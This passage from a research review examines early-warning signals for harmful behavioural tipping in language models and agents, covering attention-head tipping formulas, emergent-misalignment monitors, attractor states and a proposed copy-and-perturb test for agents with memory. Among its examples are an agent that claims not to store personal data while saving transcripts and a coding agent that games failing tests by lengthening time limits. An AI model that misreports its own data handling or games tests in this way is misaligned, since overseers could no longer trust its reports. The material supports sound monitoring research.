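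The experiment looked for one classical indicator but was unlikely to detect it, so the missing spike is also weak evidence. The student recorded activations only every five turns, which leaves one measurement before a break at turn 10, too few to show a trend, and only four before a break at turn 25. The wide spacing would also hide slowing down. If the share of a disturbance that carries over from one turn to the next rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the correlation between measurements five turns apart would rise only from 0.03 to 0.33, and an observer would need dozens of measurements to notice. A change in activations spread over four turns could also look like an abrupt break.

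### A formula for when output turns bad

Variance and autocorrelation are generic indicators because they respond to slower recovery whatever its cause. A mechanism-specific precursor is a quantity that changes because of one known process. It can give a precise forecast from little data, but it does not help predict failures that have another cause.

*Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) derives a precursor of this kind from a simplified model of an attention head, the part of a language model that sets how strongly each earlier word influences the next one. The head represents words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The dot product of two vectors is large when they are long and point in similar directions. In the simplified model, the next word is either good (B) or bad (D). The head computes a weighted average of the vectors for all the words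 in the conversation so far, and the next word is whichever of B and D has the larger dot product with that average.

Suppose that the conversation began with items P₁, P₂ and so on, and that n good words have followed. The lead of B over D is then proportional to

Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) e^(Pᵢ·B/T) − n (B·D − B·B) e^(B·B/T)

where T is a constant that sets how sharply attention concentrates on the best matches. The sum is the contribution of the opening items and stays fixed. The other term grows with every good word, provided that B·D is larger than B·B. This can happen when D is a longer vector than B and points in a similar direction. Each good word then makes the bad one a better match, and the lead reaches zero at

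n\* = Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) e^(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B/T)]

rounded up to a whole number. If the sum is negative, the output is bad from the start.

A follow-up paper, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), illustrates the formula with a neutral item A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). With T = 1 and a conversation that opens with A twice, the opening items contribute 0.303 and each good word subtracts 0.152, so the output turns bad after two good words. Inserting two items at (0.2, 0.2), which point towards D, makes the switch happen after one good word, while inserting two at (−0.2, −0.2), which point the other way, delays it until after four.

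Classical indicators would give no warning here to someone who saw only the output. When the model chooses words with little randomness, every word is good until the switch, so the variance is zero. The shrinking lead does give a warning, but measuring it requires the model's internal vectors.

The 2025 paper checked the formula on one numerical example. It correctly gave ten words, as it had to, because the algebra is exact for a single attention head. The 2026 paper used an approximate version for whole models and tested it on six, including GPT-2, with 124 to 410 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Johnson and Huo estimated B and D by averaging the vectors of six example phrases for each, then compared predictions with actual output for 18 combinations of model and prompt.

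By the paper's count, the formula was right in 16 of the 18 cases. Both misses involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", where the individual words resemble the bad answer. But the output usually turned bad at once, so a rule that always predicted an immediate switch was right in 13 cases (72%). A rule with 72% accuracy would get 16 or more out of 18 right about 9% of the time by luck. The paper's p-value of 0.0007 corresponds to a comparison with coin flips, which is easier to beat.

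Evidence for larger models is indirect. Johnson and Huo cite an outside test in which 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o responses to risky prompts contained harmful content. They consider the failure pattern compatible with their formula, but they could not apply it to that model because its internal vectors are not public. The formula applies only to a single conversation with fixed weights. For an agent that writes notes, it might predict when a session will go wrong, but not whether the problem will carry over to the next session.

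### Sudden generalization in training

In grokking, a neural network memorizes its training examples and then, long afterwards, suddenly starts to solve new ones. This is an improvement rather than lock-in, but researchers can use it to test whether warning signs precede an abrupt change caused by weight updates.

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, tested a precursor based on the order of training steps. From the same starting weights, the network takes one step on a batch of examples A and then one on a batch B, or the same two steps in reverse. If the error changes in a simple way as the weights move, the order makes no difference. The commutator defect measures how much difference it does make:

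defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖s_A‖ × ‖s_B‖)

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the weights after the two orders, s_A and s_B are the steps that each batch would produce from the starting weights, and the bars denote length.

Small networks learned six arithmetic operations on whole numbers modulo 97, and four of the operations led to grokking. In those four, the defect began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalized, at around step 1,900 to 3,400. The defect also rose in the two operations without grokking, by a factor of 30 to 50. Xu concludes that the rise is necessary but not sufficient for grokking, so an alarm based on it alone would produce false positives.

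A second paper by Xu, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), extended the test to two language-like tasks. In one, called SCAN, the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. In the other, it tracks how many brackets are open. An alarm went off when the defect reached ten times its starting level and at least 20. The alarm preceded grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked, and in at least 14 of the 15 bracket runs.

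These alarms came early but were a poor guide to timing. In the slowest SCAN run, the alarm went off at step 3,000 and grokking came at step 115,000. In two other SCAN runs that differed only in random seed, the alarm went off at step 1,500, but one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu fits a formula in which the length of the warning grows with the time to grokking. The formula describes past runs well, but the time to grokking is not yet known while a new run is being monitored.

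Adding a second signal did not solve the problem. Xu also measured how much of the weights' movement followed a single direction. This share fell before grokking in the arithmetic and bracket tasks, but in SCAN it kept rising through the transition, so an alarm that required both signals would not have gone off.

Better evidence links the defect to the cause of grokking. In SCAN, networks with added noise that increased the defect grokked at about step 8,500, while untouched networks took between 9,500 and 17,500 steps. Suppressing the movements associated with the defect delayed or prevented grokking in all three tasks. A precursor linked to the cause can still be an unreliable forecast, because other conditions also have to be met.

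In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) propose a mechanism that would produce no signal for classical indicators to detect. They deliberately trapped small linear networks, with 170 weights each, in a poor but stable solution. Networks started from random weights found the better solution after about 10 passes through the data. One trapped network took about 5,500 passes and then escaped abruptly. The average waiting time followed the same kind of exponential formula as the jumps between valleys described earlier, with a noise term proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

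This is noise-induced tipping, so variance and autocorrelation should not build up before the network escapes. The formula can predict the average waiting time but not when a particular network will escape. Even the average is hard to calculate in advance. The barrier height that fitted the observed waiting times was 0.15, about 50 times the height Ersoy and Wiesner calculated along the easiest path. Larger networks that grok without being deliberately trapped may behave differently.

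Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, mentions that Hennick and Corlouer (2026) apply the classical theory to neural network training, treating critical slowing down as a warning of transitions.

### Misalignment that appears during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples from a narrow domain, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This effect, called emergent misalignment, resembles the way an agent might acquire a harmful persona through online updates. Several researchers have looked for an order parameter, a single quantity whose value shows which state the system is in.

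Truong, Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push the weights at each step, peaks before the model's behavior changes. If this held generally, a developer could watch a number that training already produces. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, did not find a clear peak when they fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice. They saw one spike, near step 200, but considered it spurious. Sudden turns in the direction the weights moved, another proposed sign of the transition, also did not consistently match the model's behavior.

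The same experiment is a reason for caution about claims of lock-in, because what looked like a lasting change in the model was largely an effect of the data. Rao and colleagues trained the model on risky advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to repair the model, and it then resisted the second round of risky advice. This looked like hysteresis, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

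Testing behavior directly can be enough to stop fine-tuning in time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes 40-step fine-tuning runs in which researchers saved a checkpoint every five steps and tested each one for coding skill and misalignment. On average, 93% of the task learning came before misalignment appeared, so a developer could keep an earlier checkpoint and lose little skill. These tests show when misalignment starts but don't forecast it. The classical indicators would have had almost no data to work with, since each run had only eight checkpoints.

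The best results come from a monitor that measures traits inside the model. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) defined seven directions in a model's activations, similar to persona vectors, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activations had moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted on earlier training runs then estimated the share of misaligned answers.

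On three datasets not used to fit it, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (about 4 of 217) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones (about 5 of 251). A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor raised an alarm at or before the first dangerous checkpoint. The 20 include runs where the alarm came at that checkpoint rather than before it, so the count does not show how often a developer would have had time to react.

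Measuring only how far the model had moved would have worked less well. The full set of seven measurements distinguished two runs of the same model that had moved equally far along the main direction of change but gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time. When Nghiem and colleagues updated all the weights instead of a small added set, the movement reached its full size within ten steps, so its size no longer indicated how far the misalignment had progressed.

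Unlike a classical indicator, the monitor requires earlier examples of the change it is meant to detect. Nghiem and colleagues learned what that change looks like from examples of dangerous fine-tuning, and they warn that a new model or training method may require new calibration. To detect a coding agent slowly giving up on finding faults, a developer would first need examples of other agents that had done so.

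### Attractor-like regions in conversations

Conversations between models let researchers study feedback without changing any weights, because each model's output becomes the other's input. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They turned each response into a 384-number embedding and subtracted the topic's average so that differences in style and behavior remained.

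When a model debated a copy of itself, its responses moved towards a region characteristic of that model. The models started close together and drew apart over the turns, which suggests that the regions are more than fixed writing styles. The same pattern appeared in debates without assigned positions for and against, and selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated with three random seeds. In debates between different models, each tended to shift towards its partner's region, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku had a strong effect on its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily.

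Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like basins". One of their measures takes the average squared distance between a model's final responses and those of the nearest other model, then divides it by the spread of the first model's responses. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation, and every model scored above 1. But practically any two groups of points would, because the average squared distance between two groups equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centers. Two groups with identical distributions would score about 2, and four of the eight models in the comparison scored below that. The diverging paths and the repeated runs are better evidence of basins than this measure.

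These results do not prove that the regions are attractors, because Ko and Geiping did not disturb a settled conversation and check whether it recovered. A different partner keeps influencing the model, and they did not remove that partner to see whether the model went back. Twenty turns may also be too few to show that the responses had settled. The results support the existence of preferred regions, but Ko and Geiping measured neither the regions' recovery rates nor any early warning of a move between them.

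Ko and Geiping summarize a more extreme case from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very little vocabulary. The fact that so many conversations followed the same path is good evidence of a strong pull, but again not of recovery from a disturbance.

Loops between models can also become unstable in a way that the usual alarm, which relies on rising autocorrelation, would miss. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment in which repeated paraphrasing settled into alternating between two versions of a text. In a loop with discrete steps, alternation can develop when the carry-over a approaches −1, so that each deviation is followed by one of nearly the same size in the opposite direction. Variance still rises, but lag-1 autocorrelation falls towards −1.

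### Agents with persistent memory

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that tracks the autocorrelation or variance of behavior over time in a language-model agent with persistent memory. The search did not cover the wider web, so one may exist elsewhere. Some related work comes close in theory or method.

*Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model of agents that coordinate through memory. As the coupling strengthens towards the point where coordination breaks down, disagreements take longer to fade, and their variance and lag-1 autocorrelation rise. This result agrees with the earlier calculation for an agent that works in sessions, but the analysis involves no language models.

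In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that shared workplaces, exchanged messages and remembered only the last few days. Agents that could not cover their daily needs dropped out. When the researchers instructed the agents to disregard benevolence, the population quickly collapsed. They also varied the share of agents given such instructions in five steps from 0% to 100%, and found abrupt changes in how well the community survived, for example when around 25% of agents were told to disregard benevolence.

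This study calculated a classical indicator, the lag-1 autocorrelation of population size, but used it to compare communities with different values. The comparison could show which communities are fragile, but not whether the indicator rises before a particular community collapses. Population size is also poorly suited to this indicator because most agents remain from one day to the next, so successive sizes are similar even in a healthy community.

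The closest test on agents with persistent memory is *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (November 2026). Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay asked whether the contents of a memory change in a recognizable way before the agent's performance declines. The idea was that an agent that keeps recording its experience fills its memory with similar entries until it can no longer retrieve the right one. Their main statistic was the average similarity between all pairs of entries. They also chose 13 others, such as the distance from each entry to its nearest neighbor, and fixed their predictions before looking at the accuracy data.

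They applied these statistics to 805 saved memories from 13 memory designs, and none gave a reliable warning. Average similarity typically changed no earlier than accuracy did, with a median lead of zero. Distance to the nearest neighbor did best, changing a median of 50 tasks before accuracy fell, but its p-value rose from 0.005 to 0.105 after correction for the number of tests. Only 18 histories had a detectable change in both quantities, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

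In a second analysis, Gupta and colleagues measured how long before the first test after peak accuracy each sign appeared. Several signs of crowding now appeared 50 to 100 tasks before that test. But the number of stored entries also changed 50 tasks before it, and counting entries doesn't require analyzing their meaning. For memory designs left out of the fitting, forecasts based on the similarity of entries had an AUC of 0.650, compared with 0.663 for forecasts based on the number of entries alone.

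These results concern the state of the memory, not fluctuations in the agent's behavior, so they do not test critical slowing down. The same data would be hard to use for such a test because the 805 saved memories come from 154 separate histories, which leaves only about five per history. Falling accuracy is also different from lock-in, since a memory can become less useful without reinforcing any particular behavior.

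Gupta and colleagues then applied their forecasting models, without refitting them, to new agents that worked through 5,000 crafting tasks. For agents with a memory size limit, accuracy did not collapse, but 57% of the forecasts were false alarms. One design had no limit and put its entire memory into every prompt. When this design ran on gpt-5.4-mini, success fell to zero by task 2,250 and stayed there, and only 18% of the forecasts made after that point detected the failure.

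The model rejected the prompts because the memory had outgrown the model's limit of 272,000 tokens. A straight line through the memory's size at the first two checkpoints, tasks 250 and 500, predicted that it would pass the limit at task 2,055. It actually did so at about task 2,100. Measuring the memory's size twice thus gave about 1,600 tasks of warning, although the agent had been solving only 4% to 8% of its test tasks and had little performance left to lose. The same method would not help with the coding agent, whose note about time limits takes up only a few lines.

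## Testing recovery by copying and disturbing the agent

Variance and autocorrelation measure recovery indirectly, from a system's response to whatever disturbances happen to reach it. Ecologists have to work this way because they can't return a lake to an earlier state and rerun it. An agent's operator can save its memory, files and weights, restore several copies from that save, and give some of them an extra experience. The copies are identical at the start, so a consistent difference between those copies and the rest must come from the extra experience. The speed at which the difference fades measures recovery directly.

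Copies also allow an observer to measure variance at one moment. In Peter Lake, each variance came from 28 successive days, during which the lake was changing. The variance across 50 copies needs only one session. It starts at zero and grows as chance sends the copies in different directions. With carry-over a between sessions and noise variance s², as in the earlier model of an agent that works in sessions,

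variance after n sessions = s²(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2n−2))

The variance among the copies is s² after one session and s²(1 + a²) after two, so their ratio gives a even when s² is unknown. After ten sessions the variance is 1.3 times s² if a is 0.5, and 4.6 times s² if a is 0.9. The variance grows this way only if the copies keep working and writing notes. Ding and colleagues discarded each copy after one question, so differences between their copies would reflect only the randomness of the model's answers.

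### How much text it takes to move a loop

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) tested a simpler kind of feedback by feeding the small model gpt-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps and injecting foreign text at step 15. The study used three kinds of loop. An append loop adds each output to the end of a text. A replace loop keeps only the latest output, much like an agent that rewrites its summary after every session. A dialog loop adds each output as the next turn in a conversation between two roles.

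To track each run, Kaplanski turned the last 4,000 characters of its text into an embedding and sorted the embeddings into 12 clusters. The main experiment used an append loop, with 200 runs at each injection size. The injected text came from other runs of the same loop, so it read like a plausible continuation. Even without an injection, two runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time, because the model chooses its words partly at random.

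| Injected tokens | Ended in a different cluster from the undisturbed run | Excess over the 34.7% baseline | Jumped at the injection and ended in the new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

Injecting about 40 tokens (roughly two sentences) was enough to change the ending of half the runs, although the 95% interval runs from 8.5 to 242 tokens. Far fewer runs made a persistent escape, meaning that they changed cluster at the injection and were still in the new cluster at the end. With 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at the injection. Of these, 32 ended in the new cluster, 13 returned to the old one and 24 ended in a third cluster.

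The baseline was high partly because the paired runs shared only their starting text and had 30 steps to drift apart. Copying a run just before the injection would remove the first half of that drift. Each experiment also needs its own baseline. In smaller trials, off-topic text and random words changed the ending in 18% to 26% of runs, less often than chance alone did in the main experiment.

The loop in the main experiment kept only the last 12,000 characters. When Kaplanski let it keep everything, the share of persistent escapes after a 400-token injection rose from 16% to 29%, and after a 1,500-token injection it was 51%. Kaplanski's explanation is that the shorter memory drops the injected text before the run ends, but the numbers fit this poorly. Outputs were about 600 characters long, so the shorter memory held about 20 of them, and only 14 steps followed the injection. Of the runs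 that jumped after a 400-token injection, about the same share ended in the new cluster with the short memory (46%) as with the full one (43%). The main difference was that more of the full-memory runs jumped, at a point when even the shorter memory would not have been full. Each experiment may have had its own set of clusters, which could explain the difference.

A visible jump can also be an artifact of measurement. An injection of 1,500 tokens is about 6,000 characters long, so immediately afterwards it filled the 4,000-character window used for the embedding. The jump reflected the experimenter's text rather than a change in the model's behavior, and part of the later recovery was that text leaving the window. With 2,000-token injections, the rate of persistent escapes also depended on run length, rising from 31% after 30 steps to 46% when Kaplanski continued the runs to 80 steps.

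In the replace loop, 90% to 98% of runs ended elsewhere, which overstates how easily the loop can be redirected. The injected text had replaced the model's output and become the entire next input, so none of the old state was left to return to. When Kaplanski instead showed the model the text for one step and kept the model's own reply as the next input, the rate fell to between 12% and 32%. In the append loop, the same change lowered the rate from 54% to 40% with 80 tokens and from 70% to 36% with 200.

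In the dialog loop, injecting off-topic text changed the ending in 62% of runs with 5 tokens and 58% with 400. The similarity of these rates suggests that many of the runs would have ended differently even without the added text. The timing of the injection made more difference than its size. An 80-token injection changed the ending in 78% of runs at step 15 but only 52% at step 25. This may mean that conversations become harder to redirect as they go on, though the append loop showed no such decline. The evidence is only suggestive, with 50 runs at each point.

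### Disturbances that act late

An observer who checks only the next turn after a disturbance can miss its effect. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned 620 science problems into tasks of 3 to 13 dependent turns. Eight models worked through each task twice, once in a clean version and once with a plausible flaw, such as a wrong premise or a misattributed citation. Of the failures caused by flawed citations, 74% appeared only after at least two further turns, as did 58% of those caused by altered data. Changed terminology had an immediate effect in 94% of cases. The delayed flaws did no damage until a later step used the affected information.

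The agents often kept moving through the task in the meantime. With altered data, the share of tasks solved correctly fell by 34 to 53 percentage points, depending on the model, but the share of turns that advanced the task fell by less than 4, so almost nothing would have looked wrong from a measure of progress. Among effects that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared, 82.9% were still present at the final turn. The damage lasted within a task, but there were too few turns for Lyu and colleagues to distinguish slow recovery from none, and the flawed information stayed in the conversation throughout.

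Recovery can also be delayed in a stable system. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) describes how a disturbance can grow before it fades when several variables affect one another. The fastest possible initial growth is called the system's reactivity. An agent's behavior might therefore move further from normal for two sessions before returning, and a recovery curve fitted from the first session would give the wrong rate.

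### What prompts cannot restore

A tempting way to test recovery is to remind the agent of its instructions and see whether it behaves normally again. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, prove a limit on what such reminders can achieve. They treat an agent's identity as a list of features, each of which is either active or not. A feature might be a role stated in the prompt, a note in memory or a permission to use a tool. Their recovery score is 1 if a correction restores every feature that has drifted and 0 if it restores none. If prompts can change only some features, then

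recovery ≤ (drifted features that prompts can change) / (all drifted features)

If five features have drifted and two of them are in the prompt, recovery by prompt cannot exceed 0.4, however many reminders the agent gets. This follows almost directly from assuming that prompts don't change the other features. An agent that can edit its own memory may exceed this limit, because it can correct the note when prompted.

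An agent can give the right answers while its stored state is wrong. In an example from Perrier and Bennett, an agent tells a user that it never stores personal data while its memory module is saving raw transcripts. The coding agent could likewise agree to look for faults first and then read its old note the next morning. A recovery test therefore has to continue after the reminder is gone, and the observer has to check the notes as well as the answers.

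### A procedure for measuring return time

The following procedure combines these designs. It is a proposal, and nobody has yet established how well it works on agents with persistent memory.

1. Choose one behavior and a fixed rule for scoring it, such as the share of failing tests for which the agent lengthens the time limit. Save the agent's memory, files, instructions and settings, and its weights if they change.
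2. Restore 100 copies in sealed environments, where they cannot affect users or one another.
3. Give half of the copies a mild experience that runs against their present behavior. Give the other half the same number of neutral tasks of similar length. Let the copies complete the tasks and write their own notes, since a note written by the experimenter may not resemble theirs.
4. Run all the copies through the same later tasks in the same order, with memory working as usual. An unusual task then affects both groups and largely cancels out.
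5. After each session, subtract the neutral group's average score from the disturbed group's. Starting from the largest gap, fit gap(n) = gap(0) × aⁿ, where n counts sessions. The return time, in which the gap shrinks to about 37% of its size, is −1/ln a sessions.
6. Discard the copies and repeat every few weeks from a new save, with the same experience and the same tasks. A steady rise in a is the warning.

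The average gap can hide copies that never return, so the observer should count these separately. In a simplified model of the Atlantic circulation, Morr and colleagues found that the typical return time rose as the collapse approached but dropped sharply just before it. They suggest that by then the system no longer returned from the slowest starting points, so the calculation included only the faster ones.

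Mild disturbances show how quickly the agent recovers, but not how large a disturbance it can recover from. To find that limit, the observer can repeat the third step with progressively more contrary experiences and record the smallest number after which some copies fail to recover. Morr and colleagues call this the minimal critical shock. They also define basin stability, the probability that the system recovers from a disturbance drawn at random from a plausible range. In their predator-prey model, basin stability was still well above zero when the two species suddenly stopped coexisting, so it would not have been a reliable warning by itself.

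The variety of the experiences also matters. When Kaplanski injected one passage repeated many times, 54% to 58% of runs jumped and ended outside their original cluster, compared with 74% to 79% for a mixture of passages of the same total length. Five different successes with longer time limits might therefore disturb the coding agent more than the same success repeated five times.

### An invented example

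The numbers in this example are invented. In March, the coding agent lengthens the time limit for 20% of failing tests and looks for a fault in the rest. The operator makes 100 copies of the agent and gives 50 of them three tasks in which a longer limit is the right repair. Every copy then works through five sessions of 20 failing tests each. The operator repeats the procedure in June. The table gives the gap between the two groups in percentage points.

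| Session | Gap in March | Gap in June |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 |

In March, half of the gap carries over from one session to the next, so a is 0.5 and the return time is 1.4 sessions. In June, a is 0.8 and the return time is 4.5 sessions. Real results would be less smooth. With 1,000 tests per group in each session, chance moves each gap by about 2 points, so the error in a is about 0.06 in March and 0.04 in June. The 0.3 rise in a is about four times its error. The errors would be somewhat larger if the copies within a group drifted apart.

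Detecting the same rise with the same confidence in a single history would take about 200 sessions before the change and 200 after it, which is more than a year at one session a day. Testing copies takes more computing, at 500 sessions per round, but the copies can run in parallel, so each round takes as long as five sessions.

### Removing memories and reversing conditions

A longer return time suggests that the present behavior is losing stability. The operator needs different tests to find out whether an agent has already locked in, and these should be run after the original cause has gone. If the slow server is still causing failures, an agent that goes back to longer time limits may be right to do so.

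The first test removes the suspected memories. Half the copies lose the note about time limits, and the other half lose an unrelated note of similar length. If the habit disappears and stays away, removing one note was enough to correct it, and the agent was not locked in. If the habit fades and then returns as the copies write a similar note, the loop is rebuilding. If nothing changes, something else maintains the habit, such as other notes, altered files or the weights. The operator can then remove more related notes until the habit stays away. The memory exchanges by Alisch and colleagues changed behavior from the next turn, so a removal may show its first effect quickly, but a rebuilding loop would take several sessions to appear.

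The second test checks for hysteresis by changing the conditions and then changing them back. The operator could raise the share of failures caused by a slow server from 10% to 60% in steps, lower it through the same steps, and compare the agent's behavior at each level on the way up and on the way down.

Moving too quickly through the steps can produce false hysteresis. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, Subaharan (2026) gave a small language model an artificial mood, represented by a set of numbers. A fixed rule updated the numbers after every turn and added them to the next prompt. In a scripted conversation of 25 turns, the user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. The mood recovered in all five runs when the rule had no inertia or moderate inertia, but in none when it had high inertia.

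The update rule suggests that the mood is recovering slowly, even though it looks stuck. Under a steady tone, the high-inertia mood swings around its resting point, and the swings take about 27 turns to halve in size. The test ended 11 turns after the user became conciliatory. Subaharan also measured hysteresis as the area between the falling and rising parts of the mood curve. This area was 4.4 even for the version without inertia, in which the mood was the previous turn's reading, so such an area is not evidence of a second stable state.

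Saved copies of the agent allow a more reliable version of the test. The operator restores one group of copies saved before the conditions changed and another saved after, then runs both under the same conditions. If the gap between their behavior keeps shrinking, the agent is recovering slowly. If the gap stops shrinking and stays well above zero for many times the return time measured earlier, the agent probably has two stable behaviors.

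### Limits of the method

A monthly round of 500 sessions takes about 17 times as much work as running the agent once a day. Shorter sessions containing only the relevant tests would reduce this, but halving the error in the estimated return time takes about four times as many copies. Mapping the basins fully is infeasible. Morr and colleagues used 100,000 starting points at every setting for models with two or three variables, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. An operator would instead have to choose a few disturbances likely to occur in practice.

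Some environments cannot be copied. A copy can answer recorded messages from users, but those users will not react to what it does differently. If users' reactions are part of the feedback, as they were in the training of Cursor's Composer, a test without live users removes part of the feedback loop it is meant to measure. Simulated users would react, but they might behave in ways real users don't. Testing disturbed copies on randomly chosen real users would preserve the loop but could harm those users' work.

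If the provider replaces the agent's underlying model between March and June, testing the March save with the new model shows how much of the change in return time came from the upgrade.

If a disturbance never affects the relevant behavior, the agent appears to recover instantly. The copies may not retrieve the new note, or may retrieve it only in tasks that the test does not include. The operator should check the logs for whether the copies read the note, and treat a round with no initial gap as a failed test, not as evidence that the agent recovers quickly. The operator can then repeat the test with a stronger or more relevant experience and run enough sessions for a delayed effect to appear.

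Slow recovery can also come from a large memory, as an earlier section showed, and copying the agent doesn't rule this out. In the invented example, the share of the gap that disappears in each session fell from 50% to 20%. If the share of new notes in the memory fell by the same factor, the growth of the memory would explain the whole change. The size of the first gap suggests otherwise, because three new notes should have less influence in a larger memory, but they had as much in June as in March. The operator can test this by making more copies and randomly deleting notes from their June memory until it is the size it was in March. If these copies recover as quickly as the March ones did, the size of the memory was the cause.
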